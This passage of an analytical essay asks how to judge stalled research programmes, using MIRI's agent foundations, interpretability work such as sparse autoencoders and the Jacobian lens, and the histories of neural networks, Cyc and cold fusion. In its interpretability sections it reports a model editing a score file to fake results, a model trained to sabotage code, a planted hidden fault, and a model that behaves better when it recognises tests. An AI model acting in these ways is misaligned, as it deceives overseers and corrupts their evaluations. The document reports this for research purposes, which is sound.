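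MIRI as a whole had plenty of money, but it wrote in its 2024 strategy update that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that MIRI had made no effort to expand it. Supporters of agent foundations can therefore truthfully say that nobody tried the agenda with a larger team during those years.

MIRI could reply that suitable people hardly exist. Soares's 2018 remark about an unusual kind of mathematician, written almost six years before the team closed, supports this. But if MIRI wasn't trying to expand the team in 2021 and 2022, nobody knows how many such people it could have found. The remark also makes it harder to say that the wrong people did the work, because MIRI had chosen its mathematicians carefully for these problems. The version of the defence that best fits the record is that there were too few of the right people.

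In 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team. By then its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had prioritized policy and public communication. They considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella but decided to part ways. One MIRI employee explained that the leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to support it themselves, though he was personally glad it existed.

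The researchers' behaviour suggests that they had not given up on the idea. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet found funding, but was mostly setting that worry aside and going back to his research. ALTER (2024) reported that its American sister project had hired Appel to work on a related mathematical approach to AI safety. Supporters set up a new body to help several former MIRI researchers, but it received only small grants. This suggests that the researchers left because of a decision by their employer. Their persistence is weaker evidence for the idea than it might seem, because people who have spent years learning very unusual mathematics have few other places to use it.

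Others have also taken up the subject. A conference called ILIAD has brought together theorists interested in such problems. In a review written about a year and a half after the team closed, one reader of the alignment literature observed that the field was growing every year, including many agent foundations approaches. If these newer groups solve problems that MIRI failed to solve, and don't just publish more papers, that will support the claim that the agenda needed more people or different ones.

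The employee who defended the failed bet was prouder of agent foundations. He called it a "slam dunk" at the time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Whether he is right depends on what the agenda had promised. Soares wrote in 2018 that its purpose was "deconfusion", which means getting to where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. Solving these problems was never meant to tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. He wrote that a few years before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and that afterwards somebody could. By that standard the agenda had some success. But deconfusion was supposed to make it possible to align powerful AI, and in 2024 MIRI judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

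### The claim that the field recruits the wrong people

The claim that the wrong people tried is sometimes made about the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than those that humanity's survival may depend on. He compared them to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

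Wentworth's explanation begins with selection. One newcomer might spend a few months on a very hard problem, correctly see that she is getting nowhere and move into policy, while another chooses an easier problem, gets modest results and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter. Wentworth added that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they can't see where to start, and then find reasons why an easier one is worth solving.

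He blamed the way the field recruits. Many newcomers come through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. In his view these are fairly typical science and engineering students, and the hard problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist who has finished a doctorate. Physicists who understand the hard parts, he wrote, tend to see ways to attack them at once. (He was describing a level of skill rather than a qualification, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself.)

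If selection works as Wentworth described, a stall is weaker evidence against an agenda that takes on a hard problem than against one that takes on an easy problem, because work on a hard problem tends to stall even if the core idea is true. But agendas on hard problems also stall when their core ideas are false, so a stall doesn't show that an agenda was on the right track.

A funder could test Wentworth's claim about physicists by paying ten people with doctorates in physics and ten typical recruits to spend a year on the same hard problem. Wentworth and his critics would agree beforehand on what counts as progress, and judges would assess the results without knowing who had produced them. If the physicists did no better, that would be evidence against the claim. In a cheaper test, Wentworth would list the results he considers real progress before anyone looked up the backgrounds of the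 people who achieved them. If he is right, physicists should be much more common among those people than in the field as a whole.

MIRI's history provides a little evidence. Soares wrote in 2018 that many people at MIRI had backgrounds in physics, especially fundamental physics. They were willing to work on hard problems, but the research directions they began in 2017 still failed. Wentworth could answer that this was only one team, or that seeing a way to attack a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. Both answers are fair, but the second weakens the prediction. He would go too far if he said that any physicist who saw no way forward had not really understood the problem, because then no physicist's failure could count as evidence against him.

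The claim that researchers avoid hard problems is more difficult to test, because Wentworth expects them to deny it. He wrote that such a person will always find a rationalisation and, if argued out of it, will promptly find another. A researcher who has carefully considered a hard problem and decided that it can wait would look the same. A reviewer of Wentworth's post similarly objected that much of what he calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. The same reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer found his account of recruitment insightful but doubted that researchers always need to aim directly at the central problem.

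Wentworth's proposal also makes it hard for funders to tell whom to support if good work on hard problems looks like nothing for years, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. Funders would have to rely on ability and background, the same criteria used in a team appeal, with no results to show whether they had chosen badly.

Wentworth sees a shortage of people who can do deep theory, but Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), was sceptical of attempts to solve alignment through elaborate mathematics. He argued that progress in modern AI had come almost entirely from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. The success of Anthropic's AI agents at improving models through repeated trials is closer to what Aschenbrenner expected. Wentworth could reply that problems with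 a ready-made score are exactly the easy ones that the streetlight effect draws researchers to.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that the amount of work matters more than unusual talent. The essay measures the problem in person-years and estimates that it is probably easier than the Apollo programme and perhaps 10% to 20% solved. Its author wants the field to more than double its rate of growth. On that view, adding ordinary competent researchers should bring steady progress, whereas Wentworth would expect them to produce more work on easy problems and make no progress on the hard ones. The field's growth could show who is right, but only if both sides first agree on a list of hard problems.

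### The claim that nobody is clever enough

The broadest version of the claim that the wrong people tried is that human intelligence is too limited for the work. In a footnote to its 2024 update, MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first make humans smarter, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. MIRI added that people there differed in how much hope they had for technical work.

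Yudkowsky had earlier been careful not to call the problem impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that ordinary human science could solve all the difficulties he listed if people had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. The two views are compatible if the later one is about what people can do before powerful AI arrives, with few chances to correct a mistake, which would make it partly a claim about time. But it is still very different from Soares's view in 2018, when he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time with the help of good engineers.

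If the view is right, people of present ability will not solve the central problems in time, however many of them try. A solution by such people would count against it, especially if Soares and Yudkowsky had said beforehand that the problem needed smarter humans and other experts could verify the answer. If they had not named such problems in advance, they could say after any success that the problem had been easy.

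Comparing present researchers could also provide weaker evidence. If ability is what limits progress, the most able researchers should get further than the rest on the central problems, even if none of them gets far enough. If they don't, anyone who holds this view must suppose that ability only begins to help at some level no human has reached, which nobody could test today.

An example Soares gave in 2018 also suggests that ability isn't the only limit. He wrote that at twenty he could think clearly about infinity, while the best mathematicians of 1700 could not, even though they were more gifted than he was. He had learned concepts that later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, had worked out. Good concepts can thus make a problem manageable for people who would never have invented them. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that somebody still had to invent those concepts, and that alignment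 may need several people as able as Cantor within a few years.

If present-day humans are unable to do the work, one more team's failure shows almost nothing about a stalled agenda's core idea, but the next team will probably fail too. The agenda's supporters therefore can't use this view to ask for another grant. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to accept this, since they recommend making people smarter instead. One reader of MIRI's update objected that mind uploading and serious cognitive enhancement seem many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI may be only a few years off. If so, the plan to make people smarter would need a very long halt in AI development, and MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to bring one about.

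## Judging the claim that the verdict comes too early

Some of the best scientific theories looked refuted in their first years, which partly supports a request for more time. When Newton published the *Principia*, astronomers already knew that his theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion. Lakatos also recalled that the physicist Walter Kaufmann refuted Einstein's theory of relativity in the year it came out, but later experiments supported the theory.

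Lakatos concluded that critics should treat a young programme leniently and shelter it for a while from established rivals. Its first models are deliberately crude, and a rival that researchers have been repairing for fifty years will fit the known facts better. If scientists always kept the theory with fewer unexplained facts, they would hardly ever replace an old one.

Even a young programme has to make new predictions, but Lakatos was writing about theories whose predictions scientists could wait to test. Astronomers could safely wait until 1758 for Halley's comet to return, but alignment researchers need their methods before the systems those methods are meant for arrive.

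### What a timetable is worth

Someone judging a timing appeal should look first for a timetable that the founders wrote before the disappointing result. In the formula for a single failure, the product a × s is the chance that a true idea would have shown results by now, and a timetable gives roughly that figure. If the founders wrote that a true idea had an 80% chance of showing results by year five, five years without results lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.17. If they gave it only a 10% chance, the belief falls to 0.47. A supporter who says in year five that nobody expected anything before year twenty is relying on the second figure, and the early documents will usually show whether that is justified.

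Long projects normally produce intermediate results, so the judge should also check which of these arrived. If they came late but in roughly the order the founders predicted, the claim that the verdict comes too early is plausible. If none came, there is little evidence to support the founders' final date.

Dates slip in most honest research, and one postponement proves little. The judge can compare how much time supporters said was left at each point. An agenda that was ten years from its goal in 2020 and seven years from it in 2025 is late, but it is getting closer. One that was five years away on both occasions is not. (Sometimes the excuse concerns the timing of a trial instead, as when defenders of a theory of Alzheimer's disease said that doctors had given the drugs too late in the disease.)

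Anyone judging this claim also needs to know what failed. A negative result may count against the core idea or only against one technique for carrying it out, and in a young field the first technique is often poor.

### Interpretability and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability, the attempt to understand the internal workings of neural networks, is a good agenda for trying these tests because its supporters have published goals with target dates and one of its main techniques has had a well-documented failure. The invented agenda with its goal-reading tool is a small version of interpretability.

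Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a short history of the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image networks found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. The network stored more concepts than it had neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treated superposition as the obstacle the field had to overcome before it could pursue its larger aims.

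The sparse autoencoder was the main tool for removing it. At any point in its processing, a network's activity is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder has a library of patterns, d₁ to d_M, usually many more than there are neurons, and it works in two steps:

1. For each pattern it calculates a strength, f, and sets most of the strengths to zero.
2. It adds up the patterns that remain, each multiplied by its strength, to make a copy of the original activity: copy = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M, where b is a fixed starting point.

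Nobody writes the library by hand. A training program adjusts the patterns and the rule for the strengths, over a great many examples, to make this quantity small:

(size of the difference between x and the copy)² + λ × (number of strengths above zero)

The first part penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a network has two neurons, both with activity 2, and the library contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The autoencoder could copy the activity as 2A + 2B or as 2C. The second part favours 2C because it uses one pattern instead of two. Researchers then look at the texts on which C is active. If those texts are all about France, the researchers label C the "France" feature.

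Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model this way, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. But reconstructing a network's activity accurately from a few features doesn't guarantee that those features are the concepts the network itself uses, and nobody has a list of the true concepts to check them against.

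### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of sparse autoencoders, a technique its members had put a great deal of work into. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the technique was ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make possible something that simpler methods did not. A supporter could reject this auxiliary assumption, but the team adopted it before seeing the results.

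They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests to Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different disguises. Some harmless requests were designed to look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters without acting on it. The team expected a detector that used only a few readable features to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on patterns that were accidents of the training data.

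The baseline was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's raw activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A detector using about twenty features fit the data and handled new requests of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite.

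Smith and colleagues then tested whether the technique had performed poorly because its autoencoders had never been trained on the model's own side of a conversation. They retrained some autoencoders from scratch on chat data and adjusted others. Both methods improved the results, but the adjusted autoencoders used in the main comparison closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's copy of the activity. On unfamiliar requests, it scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe fitted to the activity itself, so the copy had lost some relevant information.

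The comparison was still a little unfair to the autoencoders. One autoencoder feature had shown the team that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could score well just by looking for question marks. The team removed this flaw, which helped the linear probe too. The probe's score was also too high to beat, although the team would have counted coming close as a success.

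Other groups reported similarly disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines matched the autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. The researchers had hoped for the opposite result, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described being misled by early gains that disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. Further studies found that autoencoders performed poorly at making models forget information and at steering their behaviour.

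The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still found the technique useful for exploring data and odd behaviour, and did not rule out returning to it. But it no longer expected the technique to transform the field, and suspected that the field had put too much effort into it.

The studies show sparse autoencoders failing on several different tasks, but they should count as little more than one failure of interpretability as a whole, because they all used sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind researchers could not tell how fundamental the problem was. Their autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix. Or harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle.

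The linear probe's success shows that information about harmful intent is present in the network's activity and easy to extract. This is limited support for the core idea, because a probe can detect only what its makers have labelled examples of, and interpretability researchers had hoped to find things that nobody had thought to look for.

### Practical usefulness or full understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, reports that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a broader change than giving up one technique. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving this way for some time. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, Nanda had once hoped for full reverse-engineering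 but now thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people muddle through.

The team's main criticism of its past work was that it had measured the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders that copied activity more accurately with fewer features. Nobody knew how accurate a copy had to be before it was useful, so a better score was little evidence that the research was progressing. More generally, if researchers spend two years without running a test the idea could fail, those years are poor evidence against it, but supporters can't count them as progress either.

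The team concluded from a case at Anthropic that simple methods were often enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in alignment tests, but it was also very good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

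Google DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that would be useful within two to five, in case powerful AI comes early. They set aside about two weeks to explore a new direction, and drop it if they find nothing promising. They say they can't rule out achieving full reverse-engineering with enough time and investment, but acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on that goal.

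Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand fully how networks work. He argued that a method someone understands is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give a warning before it fails. He compared practical methods to fixing software by switching settings until the problem goes away.

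Intermediate results support his defence. In 2022 researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. By late 2025 Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they checked the explanations by a slightly stricter standard. However, they used new models trained to be easy to understand, which makes the progress look somewhat greater than it is. Gao thinks the methods could be extended to existing models.

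He also acknowledged that every technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised, so the field has to use weaker ones. His next large target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. He gave no date for it and conceded that full understanding might not be possible.

One reader objected that nobody could hold a complete understanding of a large model in their head, because the model contains so much detail about the world. The reader added that if supporters reply that they only want more reliable explanations than the practical methods give, it is no longer clear what makes their programme the ambitious one. The objection is fair. Supporters could answer it by saying which of Gao's measures has to rise above zero, and on what size of model, before they would call the aim achieved.

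Supporters have a fair complaint about the DeepMind team's standard. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that if researchers keep only the work that beats simple baselines, they select for useful tricks and may discard the work that produced understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post gave the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have forecast within ten years what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but thinks too many people already do. It also thinks a researcher who has found something real should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

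### A goal for 2027

In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is the clearest deadline in the field. As of October 2026, the verdict is still open. It depends on whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year, and the words "reliably" and "most" are imprecise. Anthropic could make the goal checkable by using planted faults, as in the test proposed for the invented agenda, and setting a limit on false alarms.

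The essay described a rehearsal for such a test, in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden fault and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the DeepMind researchers noted that in an experiment of this kind, the investigators had access to a set of documents that included the suspicious ones used to train the fault. Some of the solutions amounted to a clever search of those documents, which would not be available for a real fault of unknown origin.

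Amodei gave a second date, which he seems to have meant as his actual forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a country full of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027. He hoped that limits on selling chips to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even if they spent all of it, they would have until 2029 at the latest, so on his own figures the method could easily arrive after the systems it was meant to check. He therefore called the situation a race, but added that partial advances would also reduce the danger.

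### Reading the words a model might say

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a technique that owes little to sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged the answer over a thousand varied texts:

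J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

J is a matrix, a table of numbers, because activity consists of many numbers. Multiplying the model's current activity by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of the words this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts filters out the peculiarities of any one text.

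The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, which is good evidence that it uses the pattern in its reasoning. When they removed all the strongest patterns of this kind, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

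Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several uses in safety testing. In one test, a model that was supposed to improve a system's score edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false figures. A model trained to sabotage code produced "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its replies to ordinary requests.

Another of the experiments would have interested Lakatos more, because it confirmed a new and rather surprising prediction, which is what he asked of a progressive programme. The researchers argued that if a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved,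 though they had not trained that behaviour, and most of the improvement vanished when they removed the new patterns.

Outside reviewers were impressed but had reservations. Anthropic had invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) called it an important step towards interpretability. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* judged that the technique finds something significant and that the hypothesis behind it made useful predictions, but warned against reading too much into explanations that researchers come up with after seeing their results.

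Whether this is progress depends on which aim a supporter is defending. It is clearly progress towards a tool that detects problems, though single examples don't show how many problems the lens would miss. It contributes much less to full understanding. The patterns the lens reads make up under a tenth of the model's internal activity, each is tied to a single word or fragment of a word, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A bad habit that the model carries out automatically might never appear in these readings. A supporter can therefore cite the lens to show that critics who wrote off interpretability after the autoencoder results were too hasty, but not to show that the original plan of mapping every concept is on schedule.

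### False or too late

A critic of a slow agenda may mean that its core idea is false, or that the idea cannot bear fruit before the systems it was meant for arrive. Supporters tend to answer the first charge even when the critic has made the second. The two can pull in opposite directions, as a longer version of the earlier calculation shows. Suppose that an agenda has produced nothing in five years, that the judge began at 0.5, and that the dangerous systems will arrive at the end of year eight:

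| | Fast timetable | Slow timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true idea shows results by year five | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that it does so by year eight | 90% | 20% |
| Belief in the idea after five empty years | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Chance of results in the three years left | 8% | 5% |

The supporter with the slow timetable has defended his idea well. It is nearly three times as likely to be true as the other one, and yet it is less likely to deliver in time. The same claim, that results take decades, excuses the past five years and spoils the next three. (Whether a 5% chance is worth paying for depends on the cost and on the funder's rules for stopping.)

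Supporters who want to answer the second charge have to argue about timing. They can say that the systems will come later than critics think, or that governments will delay them. A commenter defending Gao's programme made the first argument and added that AI systems might soon do much of the research, so ten years' worth of work might take less than ten years. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers give that some support, at least for problems that already have a way to score results. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* accepts that the open question is whether researchers will understand models before companies widely deploy superintelligent ones, and its author believes they can. Goodfire sells interpretability, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat.

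A defender of a stalled agenda can also argue that part of the work will be useful early. This is the strongest reply for interpretability, where probes and steering already help with testing, but it supports the practical programme better than the ambitious one.

Critics should also distinguish the charge that an agenda is too slow from the charge that its core idea is false. Someone who drops an agenda because time is short has learned nothing about whether the idea is true, and should record that time was the reason. If dangerous systems then take twenty years to arrive instead of three, that reason no longer applies.

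## What happened when neglected programmes got what they had asked for

Sometimes a neglected programme gets the data, money, time or better tools that its defenders said it lacked. Four well-documented examples are neural networks, a hand-built store of common sense called Cyc, cold fusion, and drugs that target a protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Neural networks went on to dominate AI. The other three did much less well, in different ways.

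### Neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting numerical weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights can't do certain tasks. The best-known example is to answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, w₁ or w₂, adds the results and answers 1 if the total is above a threshold, t. For this task it would need:

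- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone gives 1
- 0 ≤ t, so that no input gives 0
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that both inputs together give 0

The first line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, the sum is also more than t, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights works, so more data or a faster computer would not have helped.

A second layer removes the obstacle. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they judged intuitively that adding layers would prove sterile. Interest and funding declined afterwards, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of training the extra layers. So a supporter who asked only for money in 1970 would have been in much the same position as Prout's followers, because the field also needed a training method.

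The argument that neural networks lacked data and computing power applies to a later stall, in the 1990s and early 2000s, when rival methods often did as well on the small datasets of the time and most researchers preferred them. Hinton later said that in the 1980s the labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. He added that researchers had started from badly chosen weights and used the wrong kind of artificial neuron, so even on his account, lack of resources was only part of the problem.

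The test came in 2012, in an annual competition to recognise what photographs show. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and made an error if none of them was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever (who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team) and Hinton entered a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. Their best entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the nearest rival.

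That entry had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures, but the error rate without that set was still only 16.4%. The rivals had the same 1.2 million photographs and could have bought the same chips, so resources alone don't explain the gap. Neural networks made better use of those resources, as their defenders had claimed.

The defenders had predicted this only in part. Hinton drew up his list of obstacles after the success, and the 1986 paper on backpropagation contained no estimate of the data or computing power needed to recognise photographs. In their 2012 paper, however, Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was about 3.6%, though researchers had also improved the networks' design.

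A judge who had asked neural network researchers for a budget and a date in 1995 would probably have thought their funding appeal weak. That judgment would have been correct, but it would not have justified dismissing neural networks. The best reason not to dismiss them was an intermediate success: by the late 1990s, banks were using them to read handwritten cheques. The later breakthrough used ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built for everyone working on computer vision, and chips that manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. These resources came largely as by-products of other work, not from a funder granting the appeal, and a few persistent researchers were ready to use them.

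### Cyc

Cyc's founders took the opposite approach. The computer scientist Doug Lenat thought AI programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it down for them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and language understanding had trouble scaling up "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge". They wrote that AI researchers had for years understood enough to build such a base, but "no one has sat down and done it".

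Their plan was unusually easy to check. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, encoding them would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade. In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles, which would be an early sign of progress. If they could not represent an example of each of some 400 kinds of article within a few years, they would rethink the entire project.

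However, the same paper already contained a timing appeal. Lenat and colleagues wrote that if Cyc failed to improve the programs connected to it, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", the size at which the benefits would rise sharply. They didn't say where the knee was, so a critic could never show that Cyc had passed it.

Lenat (1995) recalled in *CYC* that the plan had been to write a million axioms by hand, which was expected to be enough for Cyc to start gathering knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. By November 1995 his team had spent a person-century and entered about a million axioms. Cyc's knowledge included the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table.

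Lenat wrote that Cyc was now moving towards the point where it could support learning, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. He also called the precise number of axioms a red herring. This was sensible, since one general rule about occupations can replace a million particular ones. But dismissing the number also meant that nobody could hold his team to the results that were supposed to follow once they reached it.

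Cyc's target dates kept slipping. In 2001 Lenat hoped that internet volunteers would bring Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007, but they did not. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. One early job was to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Liu, in *Cyc*, put the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and found no evidence of general intelligence. The labour was about thirteen times what the founders had estimated for the encyclopedia, and the number of rules was thirty times the million axioms.

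Cyc's supporters can hardly say that it lacked money or time. Lenat's company survived as a business, but Cyc never became able to learn by itself from ordinary text. Its builders met an impressive target for how much knowledge they entered, but outsiders could infer very little from that about what the system would be able to do. Anyone judging a similar plan should ask what the system will be able to do with a million axioms that it could not do with half a million.

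A different defence is that other researchers never had a fair chance to use Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Closed access may explain why few people adopted Cyc, but not why the company's own staff, who had full access, never got it to the promised point.

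In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed a new use for Cyc, combining it with large language models. They recommended this because the models' answers are plausible but not always correct, whereas a user can inspect every step of Cyc's reasoning. Researchers could test this by counting a language model's mistakes with and without Cyc. The proposal is reasonable, but its aim is more modest than the founders' original one.

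The strongest evidence against Cyc's original plan came from machine learning, the rival approach. In 1995 Lenat argued that statistics could not settle whom "they" referred to in the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". He thought that machine learning would probably never scale up without a store of common sense to start from. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, now routinely handle such sentences without anyone first writing a million axioms for them. Their success showed that learning was possible without a hand-built base, which Cyc's slow progress alone could not have shown.

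### Cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple electrical cell. They passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, so that deuterium entered a piece of palladium. The cell, they said, gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. According to ITER's *Cold fusion*, laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result without conclusive success, and the main journals and institutions eventually closed the case. (ITER is building a giant reactor for conventional hot fusion, so it has a stake in the subject.)

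Google reopened the question of cold fusion in 2015 with a $10 million programme, staffed by researchers from several universities, a national laboratory and Google itself. Berlinguette, Chiang, Munday and colleagues reported the results in Nature in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They wrote that the scientific community might have judged the idea prematurely, and that nobody had yet credibly created and thoroughly studied the conditions in which the effect was supposed to occur. This is a careful version of the "never properly tried" claim, made by researchers who had the funding to test it.

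They followed up three kinds of claim, one of which was that certain metal powders give off unexplained heat when heated in hydrogen. Physics World reported that the team modelled, built and tested several calorimeters, instruments that measure heat, to find all the ways heat could enter or leave the experiment unnoticed. They then tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat. If one sample in a hundred produced measurable excess heat, the chance of finding none in 420 independent samples would be about 1.5%. The samples were probably not fully independent, but anyone who still defends the claim has to explain what was wrong with all of them.

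In the mid-1990s, physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had also fired pulses of deuterium at palladium and reported finding tritium, a form of hydrogen that fusion can produce. The Google team found no sign that its own version of the experiment produced any tritium.

The remaining claim was that fusion starts only when palladium holds a very large amount of deuterium. The team could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations, so for this claim the well-funded trial was another implementation failure, and a defender can still truthfully say that nobody has tested it properly. The researchers thought both palladium experiments deserved more work.

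The more demanding a defender says the necessary conditions are, however, the less he can rely on the observation that made people take cold fusion seriously. If a team with $10 million could not reliably create those conditions, it is harder to believe that Fleischmann and Pons created them in 1989 with much simpler equipment. The defender can say that they were lucky with their palladium, but then their result gives other researchers almost nothing to work from.

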